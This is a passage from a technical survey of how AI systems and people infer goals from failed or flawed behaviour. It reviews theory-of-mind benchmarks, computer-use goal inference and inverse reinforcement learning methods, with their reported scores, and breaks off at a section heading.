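*AutoToM* (2025), mentioned earlier as a way to handle situations without written rules, also chooses which beliefs and goals to include in its model. Liao and colleagues built PIP-ToM on such a model in October 2026. It keeps a separate record of what each character saw, did and heard, and notes where each piece of information came from. It then checks each possible answer against the evidence that the character in question had. PIP-ToM multiplies part of the answer's score by a number above 1 if the evidence supports the answer, or by a number below 1 if the evidence contradicts it.

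The table gives the percentages of correct answers that Liao and colleagues report. The middle three columns are for MuMA-ToM and the last two are for MMToM-QA.

| Observer | Object beliefs | Help or hinder | Beliefs about another's goal | Beliefs | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o alone | 85.3 | 57.0 | 48.3 | 55.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 | 98.0 | 49.7 |
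| LIMP with GPT-4o | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 50.7 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 88.3 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 96.7 | 69.3 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 96.7 | 84.3 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 90.3 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 91.3 |

Models have improved a lot on MuMA-ToM, where GPT-5.4 on its own now has a higher average score than LIMP or AutoToM with GPT-4o. On MMToM-QA, GPT-5.4 does as well as people on the belief questions, but its 49.7% on the goal questions is no better than chance.

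Gemini-3.5-Flash, another recent model, has a similar weakness, as Liao and colleagues' breakdown by question type shows. Without PIP-ToM, it correctly answered 90.7% of the questions with a stated condition and about two thirds of two other types. It scored 2.7% on the open-and-close questions, slightly worse than GPT-4V had done more than two years earlier. Although it can track beliefs almost perfectly, it still treated an opened container as a sign that the person wanted what was in it. With PIP-ToM, it scored 98.7% on these questions.

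That is striking because looking in a cupboard without finding the object is a very common kind of failure. The result may depend partly on the wording, since a model could interpret the description as meaning that the person found the object and the record ended there. Adding "and takes nothing out" to the text would test this.

PIP-ToM's scores should be read with some caution because its rules follow the kinds of question in these suites. The rules set which evidence counts for a belief, a goal or an attempt to help, and how strongly. One group of rules, about the effect of what someone says, can cut part of an answer's score to a hundredth, which may be enough to decide the answer. Without the rules that match evidence to the question, PIP-ToM with GPT-4o fell from 90.3% to 70.5% on the goal questions, close to AutoToM's score. Both systems also worked from a prepared list of events,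 so they did not have to interpret the video.

Liao and colleagues ran a more demanding test of beliefs, using 50 stories from a text suite. Each story has four versions. A character sees an object in one place, and someone then moves it to one of two other places, with or without the character seeing. If the character missed the move, the observer should give the same answer wherever the object went. If the character saw it, the answer should change with the new place. GPT-4o got all four versions right for 6% of the stories, AutoToM for 18% and PIP-ToM for 96%. AutoToM's 96.7% on the belief questions in MMToM-QA is therefore weak evidence that it can distinguish what a character knows from what is true. The stories also differ from the household videos in other ways, but a set of matched versions is much harder to pass with a simple rule, and the same design would work for testing goal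 inference.

### Homes where people make mistakes

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *HelpMeOut* that household suites, including Watch-And-Help and the open-ended cooking suite of Ghose and colleagues, generally assume people are competent. The searchers in MMToM-QA open the wrong cupboards only because they don't yet know where things are. They never forget which cupboards they have checked or pick up a fork when they want a spoon.

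*Smart Help* (2024) partly relaxes the assumption by giving people different abilities, so the helper has to infer what someone can do as well as what they want. For example, a person who never opens a high cupboard may not need anything in it, or may be unable to reach it.

HelpMeOut contains 20,000 episodes of everyday tasks, 12,000 of which include an error modelled on studies of people with dementia, strokes and brain injuries. For example, someone making instant coffee may pour the water but never stir, or pick up a fork to add sugar. The generator plans a correct performance and then alters it, so every flawed episode has a correct counterpart. Two clinical experts judged most of the errors plausible.

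The observer knows the task from the start, so this tests error detection rather than goal inference. It is hard for recent language models. On 60 episodes, the larger models with reasoning switched on, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised their first alarm at the right step in 42% to 50% of the flawed episodes and raised false alarms in 30% to 77% of the correct ones. For people, the figures were 73% and 17%.

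A tester could turn these episodes into a goal-inference suite by hiding the name of the task. The 5,346 omissions would be the most useful. In these, the person leaves out part of the task and then declares it finished, so each is a failed demonstration with a known goal. Many would be too easy, because coffee powder, a cup and hot water suggest coffee whether or not anyone stirs it. The tester would need pairs of tasks that use the same objects, where leaving out a step of one makes it look like the other.

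Generated mistakes still lack many features of real ones. In HelpMeOut, people finish one part of a task before starting the next, and an early lapse never makes a later action impossible. The episodes are lists of actions, without the hesitation, fumbling and glances that often show an onlooker that something is wrong. Recordings of real people would include these. A head-mounted camera is particularly useful because it shows the wearer's hands and roughly where they are looking, so an observer could see a person look at the right cupboard and then open the wrong one.

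Some recordings of this kind exist. *HoloAssist* (2023) contains first-person recordings intended for AI assistants. Wang and colleagues describe CaptainCook4D, in which people with head-mounted cameras cook from recipes and depart from them to produce errors. Another collection has sensor data from people acting out mistakes typical of dementia. The recipe shows what the cook was meant to make, information that collections of accident videos lack. But someone who leaves out the salt on purpose knows it is missing, and may not pause, taste the soup and go back to the cupboard as a forgetful cook would. To capture that behaviour, a tester would have to ask people what they intend to make before they start, record them without asking for errors, and keep the recordings of meals that went wrong.

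## Text suites and how models score on them

Some of the errors language models made in the gridworlds came from reading the picture, which a story doesn't require. But a narrator's choice of verb can reveal the goal. "He tried to put the magazines in the cabinet" states the goal, whereas a model would have to infer it from "he walked into the cabinet doors twice with his arms full". Many text suites state the goal and ask about something else, usually what a character believes.

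### Stories built from a template

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, built the BigToM stories from a causal template. It lists a story's parts (a setting, a desire, an action, what the character perceives, what they believe, and an event that changes the world) and which parts cause which. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each part, and the researchers chose which sentences to show. They filled in 200 templates and combined the sentences from each in 25 ways, which gave 5,000 questions.

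In one story, Noor, a barista, wants to make a latte with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In forward questions, the model is told whether Noor saw the swap and has to predict what she believes or will do next. In backward questions, it is told what she does, but not whether she saw the swap, and has to infer what she believes. If she reaches for the oat milk again, she probably knows about the swap. If she makes the latte with the milk in the pitcher, she probably doesn't.

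The backward questions were the hardest, even for people, who got 82% right when the character knew about the change and 72% when the character didn't. When asked directly, without being told the character's initial belief, GPT-4 scored 86% and 53% respectively. It got both versions of a story right only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This rose to 58% when it was given one worked example that included the reasoning. Most of the other models scored far below chance, so they were consistently choosing the wrong belief.

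Some of these characters are about to fail. Noor will serve the wrong milk, and in another story Mei dives for an oyster that an octopus has already opened and found empty. But the stories state what Noor and Mei want, so the backward questions test whether models can infer beliefs, not goals. Deleting the stated desire wouldn't be enough to make Noor's story a test of goal inference, because Noor also fills the pitcher with oat milk, which reveals the goal.

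### A game show described in words

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, did ask about goals. They wrote 18 descriptions of a game show in which Alice is heading for a gold, silver or bronze trophy. In some, any key opens any door. In others, a key opens only doors of its own colour, or only doors of a different colour. The rest have no doors and give distances and directions. Forty-six people rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely Alice was to want each trophy.

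Their system, NIPE, uses GPT-3.5 only as a translator. Sentences about the course become constraints on a map, sentences about the rules become PDDL actions, and sentences about Alice become observations. The system draws a map that fits the constraints, and an inverse planner works out the probability of each trophy. It assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational and that she prefers trophies that are cheaper to reach:

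P(goal) ∝ 1 / (cost of the shortest plan for the goal)

NIPE's answers correlated with people's at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 alone and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 alone. When keys opened only doors of a different colour, GPT-4's correlation was close to zero and GPT-3.5's was negative, as if GPT-3.5 had matched keys to doors of the same colour despite the rule.

In one description without doors, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver three steps south and the bronze five steps south. Alice walks four steps south. People and NIPE favoured bronze, but both language models favoured silver. Ying and colleagues suggest that the models chose silver because it was closer, but it was closer only from Alice's starting point. After four steps she is one step from both silver and bronze, but she has walked past the silver.

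The comparison is a little uneven, because NIPE's translator was given two or three examples of descriptions paired with code, while the language models were given only the same instructions as people. NIPE also assumes that Alice plans almost perfectly. If she had wanted silver but miscounted her steps, NIPE would have assigned a high probability to the wrong goal.

### The closed restaurant

One text study, *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* by Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, does contain a real failed attempt. An agent looking for lunch starts in a room where it can see only a Chinese restaurant, which is open. It walks past it until it can see a Japanese restaurant, finds that one closed, and turns back to eat Chinese food. A Mexican restaurant is also open.

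The agent most likely prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. In a control version, it takes the same route and eats the same meal, but the Japanese restaurant is open. No firm ranking explains this, so the agent probably has weak preferences or is choosing at random.

The researchers' ideal observer model shows why the closed door matters. In this model, the agent initially gives each restaurant a 95% chance of being open, and moves to a random room 1% of the time. Someone who likes Japanese food best therefore has a 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, chance of walking past the Chinese restaurant, while someone who likes Chinese food best would do so only by a random slip. For someone who wants Japanese food, turning back towards the Chinese restaurant is the natural next step if the Japanese one is closed, but very unlikely if it is open.

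Every method received the map, what the agent could see from each room, and the same 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes, each with a starting probability of 5%. The hybrid method, LAIP, uses GPT-4o to estimate how likely each possible move would be under each hypothesis, then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. ReAct and Reflexion are prompting methods designed for language-model agents. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and in Reflexion, it reflects on its earlier answers. The table gives averages over ten runs.

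| Method | Closed: probability of "Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican" | Open: total for three hypotheses of weak or random preference |
|---|---|---|
| LAIP | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| Chain-of-thought in a single prompt | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o asked directly | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| Reflexion | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Starting probability | 5% | 15% |

When asked directly, GPT-4o treated a walk towards the Japanese restaurant as evidence against wanting Japanese food, and lowered the probability it gave to the best explanation. It gave this explanation slightly more probability (1.9%) when the restaurant was open, whereas LAIP's figure fell from 48.4% to 0.3%. ReAct and Reflexion raised the probability that the agent preferred Chinese food, which it ended up eating.

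The observer has mistaken the outcome for the goal, which is the error a failed demonstration should expose. But the agent planned well and was unlucky, so an observer can pass by tracking what the agent could see, without allowing for any mistake in its planning.

### What the hybrid is given

The second study tested seven language models on ten routes, including the two above. The table shows how closely each model's probabilities correlated with those of the ideal observer. In the first column, ordinary code applies Bayes' rule, and in the second, the language model does the arithmetic itself. In the third, the model gets all of LAIP's steps in one prompt, and in the fourth, it gets only an instruction to think step by step.

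| Model | LAIP | LAIP, model does the arithmetic | LAIP's steps in one prompt | "Think step by step" | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – | – |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
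| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

One objection to LAIP is that it gives the model the structure of the problem. It tells the model to take each possible preference and predict what the agent would do, which is most of inverse planning. The results for GPT-4o support this objection. GPT-4o did slightly better without the external arithmetic and still reached 0.80 when it received the steps in a single prompt, so it mainly lacked the method. The smaller models needed both the method and the external arithmetic.

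LAIP's high scores therefore show that GPT-4o could predict what someone with a given preference would do, but didn't use those predictions on its own to infer preferences from behaviour. They don't show that it infers goals well without help. The comparison with the ideal observer also favours LAIP, because both reason in the same way. Gelpí and colleagues had no human answers for these routes and relied on the close match between people's answers and a similar model's in the original food-truck experiment.

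LAIP's results on MMToM-QA can be compared with people's, because that suite does have human answers. On the open-and-close questions, with text alone, LAIP raised GPT-4's score from 2.7% to 80.4%, well above the human score. On the questions that state what the person doesn't believe, the gain was only about four percentage points.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's inferences about beliefs and desires match its predictions of actions. A character called Jason can open a box or a basket. The test covers all 243 combinations of what he believes, what he wants and what the containers hold, and records GPT-4o's estimate of how likely he is to open each one. Applying Bayes' rule to these estimates gives the beliefs and desires that GPT-4o should infer from his choice if it is consistent. An earlier version of the test, in *Proceedings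 of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), compares these with what the model infers when asked. It also has a more lenient standard that accepts any inference from which the model would predict the action. This approach needs no human answer key, but a model could be consistent and still wrong about people.

### Judging someone by what they could know

A similar gap appears in Gu, Tafjord and colleagues' *SimpleToM* (2024), a set of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must answer whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would give 50% on each question.

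| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character didn't know the relevant fact, yet it called the character's behaviour unreasonable more than half the time. Judging Mary's purchase fairly means separating its bad outcome from what she knew at the time, as an observer of failed attempts must also do.

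Reasoning before answering helped less than might be expected. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep a safe distance because of the snake, though the neighbour couldn't know it was there. Reminding the models of their own answer to the first question worked better. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on judging behaviour from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o reached only 42.2%.

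A model that judged every behaviour reasonable would score 100% on the last question, because the character never knows the crucial fact and always acts accordingly. The low scores show that models strongly tend to blame people for what they couldn't know, but a high score wouldn't prove that a model can tell an innocent mistake from a careless one. To test that, the suite would need matching stories in which Mary has seen the mould.

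The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so the model must infer that nobody can see into a closed can. Gu and colleagues criticise BigToM for stating what characters do or don't perceive, sometimes implausibly, as when a man showing a documentary with a projector doesn't notice a power cut.

Models may also recognise what someone wants without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studies messages whose literal content differs from the sender's goal. It finds that the goal can be read from a model's internal activity even when the model's reply addresses only the literal message. Some models no longer showed this gap between inferring the goal and acting on it, at least for the kind of intent studied. A wrong reply is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to infer the goal.

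### Learning a motive over several rounds

Watching someone repeatedly should make their goals clearer. Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction* describes a game in which people learn to predict another player's choices by working out motives such as greed or risk aversion. These motives stay fairly stable even when the situation changes.

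*Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on this game. The best ones predicted players' choices almost as accurately as people did, but their accuracy didn't improve over the rounds. The models also played an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to check up on another. Unlike people, they couldn't apply what they had seen of a player's motives to this second game.

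The lack of improvement is more informative than the overall accuracy, because a model can predict many choices correctly from a general idea of how people behave, without learning anything about the player. Showing such a model more attempts by the same player won't help it distinguish a bad plan from an unusual goal.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports more favourable results for models in the inspection game. Prompting models to reason about the opponent's next move raised their payoffs, and GPT-5 did about as well as people. This doesn't contradict the other study, because a player can do well in one game without forming an idea of the opponent that applies elsewhere. Both games show whether a model can learn about someone from their choices, but neither involves a failed attempt, so they test only part of inferring a goal from a failure.

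### Failed attempts in prose

Few text tests use failed attempts, and there seems to be no large suite in which the reader has to infer an unstated goal from one. The closest tests are small parts of two broad suites. One is *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 31 social abilities, including the completion of failed actions, which Meltzoff tested in toddlers. The best GPT-4 result across all the abilities was 75.3%, compared with 86.1% for a group of graduate students.

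These totals are almost no use for judging how well models understand failed actions. The suite has 2,860 questions, but the guaranteed minimum for each ability of this kind is only 20. If only 20 questions cover failed actions, a model could get them all wrong and lose less than one percentage point overall.

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same list of abilities for its 8,513 items. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80% overall, and on task types that earlier suites had used, average accuracy on most questions was between 90% and 100%. A test of failed actions in the familiar format may therefore be too easy to separate good models from very good ones. GPT-5.1 also wrote many of the items, though people checked them all.

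GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published scores on failed attempts told in prose. GPT-4o's low scores on the closed restaurant are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Goals in computer-use logs

Records of people using computers contain a lot of ordinary behaviour, including many mistakes. In *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) made a goal-inference test from recordings that other researchers had collected to train software agents. In each recording, a person carried out an assigned task on a website or an Android phone. The model receives the screens and actions and has to describe the task in its own words.

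Two descriptions match if completing either task would also complete the other. "Buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" and "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh" match only partly, because a later train would satisfy the second but not the first. People's descriptions fully matched the original task 80% of the time on websites and 76% on phones. The corresponding figures were 44% and 59% for GPT-4, and 58% and 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

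Berkovitch and colleagues assume that every recording achieves what the user wanted, so they count a description as wrong if the recorded actions don't fulfil it. If a user wanted the earliest train but booked a later one by mistake, an observer who correctly inferred the goal would be marked wrong. The scoring would need to change before anyone could use it on failed sessions.

*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) uses messier recordings, in which people switch between several tasks. Its system must identify the tasks, where each began and ended, and how they divide into smaller goals, without a list to choose from.

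The richest record of people struggling is the video in *GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 54 novices using programs such as Photoshop and Excel for 67.5 hours over 120 sessions. The novices said aloud what they were doing and thinking, so the tester has evidence of the goal from the person who had it. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the narration into questions and answers, and people checked them. The models under test saw the screen recordings without the sound.

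Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest both at picking the user's immediate goal from four options, with 71.4%, and at recognising which of nine states the user was in, with only 44.6%. The models' most common mistake was to take frustration or troubleshooting for purposeful work or exploration. The evidence can be ambiguous, since someone who keeps pressing undo may be lost or comparing two designs.

Yang and colleagues report goal inference over all the segments together, so the 71.4% doesn't show how well Claude inferred goals when users were stuck. On a related task, it recognised only 9% of the moments when a user needed help. Telling it what state the user was in raised this to 37%, but improved its choice of goal by about one percentage point.

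## Robot and reward-learning tests with flawed demonstrations

A robot that learns a household job by watching has to work out which outcomes are better than others, without a list of possible goals. It must also be able to use what it learns to guide its actions in a room it hasn't seen, so it usually learns a reward function, which gives each situation a score. Recovering a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The tester then has a program pursue the recovered reward and measures how well it does by the true reward function.

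Standard methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so they get the reward wrong when the demonstrations aren't close to optimal. The classic alternatives, from 2016 to 2019, each also give the learner labels for the failures, a ranking of the attempts, or some tasks with known rewards.

### Failures as examples to avoid

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, gave the learner one set of demonstrations labelled as successes and another labelled as failures. Their method describes behaviour by features, such as the number of steps a robot spends beside a person, and gives every feature two weights:

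reward = Σ (wₖ + vₖ) × featureₖ

The weight wₖ comes from the successes. It rises when the learner shows less of a feature than they do, and falls when it shows more. The weight vₖ comes from the failures:

vₖ = (learner's average for feature k − failures' average for feature k) / λ

Suppose the robot spends six steps beside a person in the failed demonstrations, and the learner currently spends two. Then v is −4/λ, so standing beside people reduces the reward. The method starts with a large λ, so the failures have almost no effect at first, and then gradually reduces λ.

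In a simulated grid, a robot had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. Learning from both failed and successful demonstrations brought it closer to the intended behaviour than learning from successes alone. This held even when the researchers raised the number of starting positions for the successes from 5 to 2,000 and kept only 5 for the failures. They found similar benefits in a simulated factory and with data from a telepresence robot. The robot data were 47 drives in which an expert steered politely around a person, and 59 simulated drives in which someone deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close.

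None of these failures came from a sincere attempt at the task. The simulated ones came from agents that succeeded at earning a different reward, such as one for hitting the obstacle. Someone who sincerely tries and fails usually does most things right. The adult whose hand slipped off Meltzoff's dumbbell gripped it and pulled, as anyone succeeding would, and a learner that saw only his failures would learn to avoid gripping and pulling.

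The method works better when it also learns from successful demonstrations. In one condition, the failing agents sought both the target and the obstacle, and the learner still headed for the target. But the successful demonstrations had already revealed the goal.

Later work has mostly kept the idea of avoiding failures. *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Li and Zhang) applies it to virtual grasping. *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) trains a network to measure how much an agent's behaviour differs from past failures, and uses the difference as a reward. This can help an agent learn a task without working out what the failed attempts were meant to achieve.

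### Going beyond the best attempt

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, ranked the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to give better attempts a higher total reward. If attempts A and B have total rewards R(A) and R(B), the network's probability that B is better is

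P(B better than A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the network assigns total rewards of 1 and 3 to two clips, the probability that the second is better is about 88%. Training raises the probability of the correct order across many pairs of short clips. A separate program then learns to maximise the reward, and it can outperform the best demonstration if the network has learned what makes one attempt better than another.

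For each of eight Atari games, the researchers recorded 12 attempts by game-playing programs at different stages of training and ranked them by score. T-REX received the screen images with the score hidden. The table compares the best demonstration with T-REX's average score in the best of three training runs. The last column shows whether the learned reward matched the true score on attempts T-REX had not been given, including much better ones.

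| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Did the learned reward match the true score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | Yes |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Yes |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Yes |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | Yes |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Yes |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Less well |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Poorly |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Less well |

The largest improvement came in Q*bert, even though the learned reward was one of the worst. The program found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner, yet the program that pursued it still beat the best demonstration. Task success therefore measures goal inference only indirectly, because a program can do well while pursuing something other than what the demonstrator wanted.

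T-REX can learn from imperfect rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. Online workers who ranked the Atari attempts put 63% to 88% of pairs in the right order, and with their rankings T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In the simulated robot tasks, it also learned useful rewards when the researchers assumed that a learner's later attempts were better, a cue that Meltzoff's toddlers did not have.

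Rankings are no help when demonstrators are equally good but at different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead give the learner a limit, ε, on how far each demonstrator falls short. A reward remains possible only if, for every demonstrator,

best achievable total − demonstrator's total ≤ ε

Each new demonstrator can rule out more rewards. In a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers scored the truly best behaviour under the recovered reward and measured how far it fell short of the highest possible score, so zero is ideal. This gap fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled demonstrations, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

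Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on demonstrators that could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. On average, it preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the standard method and 50% for a reward that treats all answers alike. But someone has to supply the limits, and limits that are too strict exclude the true reward. They suggest tuning the limits when nobody knows the right values.

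### Learning how the demonstrator plans

A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use this example to show why an observer needs to know about systematic mistakes. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long work takes won't infer that the student wanted to be late. But nobody has a complete list of human biases, so the researchers tried to learn them from data. They wrote behaviour as

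behaviour = D(world, reward)

where D is the demonstrator's way of planning. Their first method trains a neural network to imitate D on tasks with known rewards. It then keeps D fixed and looks for the reward that best explains the behaviour on other tasks. Their second method has no known rewards. It starts by assuming that the demonstrator is optimal, then adjusts D and the rewards together.

The researchers simulated 12 demonstrators in 14 × 14 mazes. Six planned without random slips: one was optimal, one looked only a short way ahead, two misjudged the risk of stumbling, and two valued immediate rewards too highly. The other six planned in the same ways but also slipped at random. The table shows, for each group of six, the average share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward.

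| What the observer assumes or learns | Without slips | With slips | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learns D from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learns D without known rewards | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator, with exact planning instead of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

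Shah and colleagues conclude that replacing exact planning with a neural network hurts performance far more than learning the biases helps. This is true for the demonstrators without slips, but the exact planner did very badly on several of the demonstrators with slips, and the learning methods had the best overall averages.

For the demonstrators without slips, learning their biases gave almost no advantage over assuming they acted optimally, with the same kind of network. The researchers suspect this is because the demonstrators usually reached the best square in the end. An observer could find that square from where they stopped, without understanding their detours.

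The most revealing result showed that a system can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about what the demonstrator wants. It came from a version that had no known rewards and did not start by assuming the demonstrator was optimal. This version correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves in mazes with rearranged walls, compared with 63.6% for the version that did start with that assumption, but its inferred rewards yielded only 2.6% of the maximum.

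### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. Suppose someone can choose tea or coffee and always takes tea. At least three explanations fit:

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward |
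| −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are |

All three predict tea every time, so watching more choices cannot distinguish them. The same construction works for any behaviour and any reward, because some way of planning always turns that reward into that behaviour. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

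Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the way of planning. By this measure, the explanation that a person wants the opposite and always chooses badly is almost as simple as the explanation that they choose well, since the program only needs two extra minus signs. "Takes tea whatever the rewards are" is simpler still in realistic cases, because it leaves out all the detail about human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but do not prove it, and the result also depends on using a reasonable programming language.

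To infer goals from flawed behaviour, an observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. With the right assumptions, mistakes can be useful evidence. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so their choice does show this, but only if the observer knows that they are an optimist.

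Any benchmark score therefore also reflects the observer's starting assumptions. T-REX receives a ranking of the attempts, one of Shah and colleagues' methods receives the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, and SIPS receives a model of the planner that produced the behaviour. These inputs are legitimate, but one observer may outscore another because its assumptions are more suitable, even if it reasons no better from the behaviour. Testers should report what information each observer received and test it on agents that break its assumptions.

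### What language models can add

This result also applies to people. Yet they often agree about what someone wants, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the behaviour itself. Language models may learn many of these assumptions from text.

Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. It would be absurd to believe that a world champion playing in public for a large prize was trying to lose and failed, though this is logically possible. If a parent wins a chess game against their young daughter at home, the parent may well have been trying to lose without making it obvious, and won because the daughter missed every chance. The moves could be identical in both games, but what people know about championships and parents makes different goals likely.

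This is a good reply to the practical worry, but it doesn't refute the proof. A language model given a description of the setting can supply assumptions that a record of moves alone lacks. Those assumptions can be wrong, as Gemini-3.5-Flash's seemed to be about people who opened a container and took nothing. A fair test would present the same moves in different settings and check whether the model's answer changes when it should.

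### From a paintbrush to art supplies

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to carry a demonstrated goal over to new objects. Suppose someone shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the objects available for the next class are modelling clay, a toothbrush and a broomstick. The robot should pack the clay, even though the toothbrush has a similar name to the paintbrush and the broomstick has a similar shape.

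GIFT first learns a reward from the demonstrations in the usual way. It also gives GPT-4o descriptions of the person's preferred movements alongside ordinary ones, such as the shortest path, and prompts it to infer the intention that explains the difference. When new objects appear, GPT-4o uses that intention to match each one to an object from training or mark it as irrelevant. If it matches clay to a paintbrush, for example, GIFT scores a movement involving the clay as if the clay were a paintbrush, without changing the learned reward.

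The researchers tested GIFT on four tasks with a simulated robot arm: carrying a mug, sweeping things away from a spill, packing a backpack and filling a drawer. They used just over 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. They compared GIFT with methods that matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking GPT-4o without telling it the intention. Each method had to predict which of two movements the person would prefer, with 250 pairs per scene. GIFT beat the next-best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two.

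The comparison with GPT-4o alone is the most useful, because it shows that the inferred intention added information beyond the model's general knowledge of objects. A paintbrush by itself fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but only the first, broader intention includes clay. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that language models can vary in how broadly they describe an intention, and GIFT does not yet abstain when uncertain.

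The simulated demonstrations came from the true reward, so they were not flawed. The researchers also collected demonstrations on a real robot arm, partly because people may demonstrate tasks imperfectly, but they did not vary or measure how flawed these demonstrations were. GIFT again favoured the clay for the backpack and a phone for the drawer of valuables. It also received written labels for the objects, so the test did not cover recognising them.

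### A partner with a hidden target

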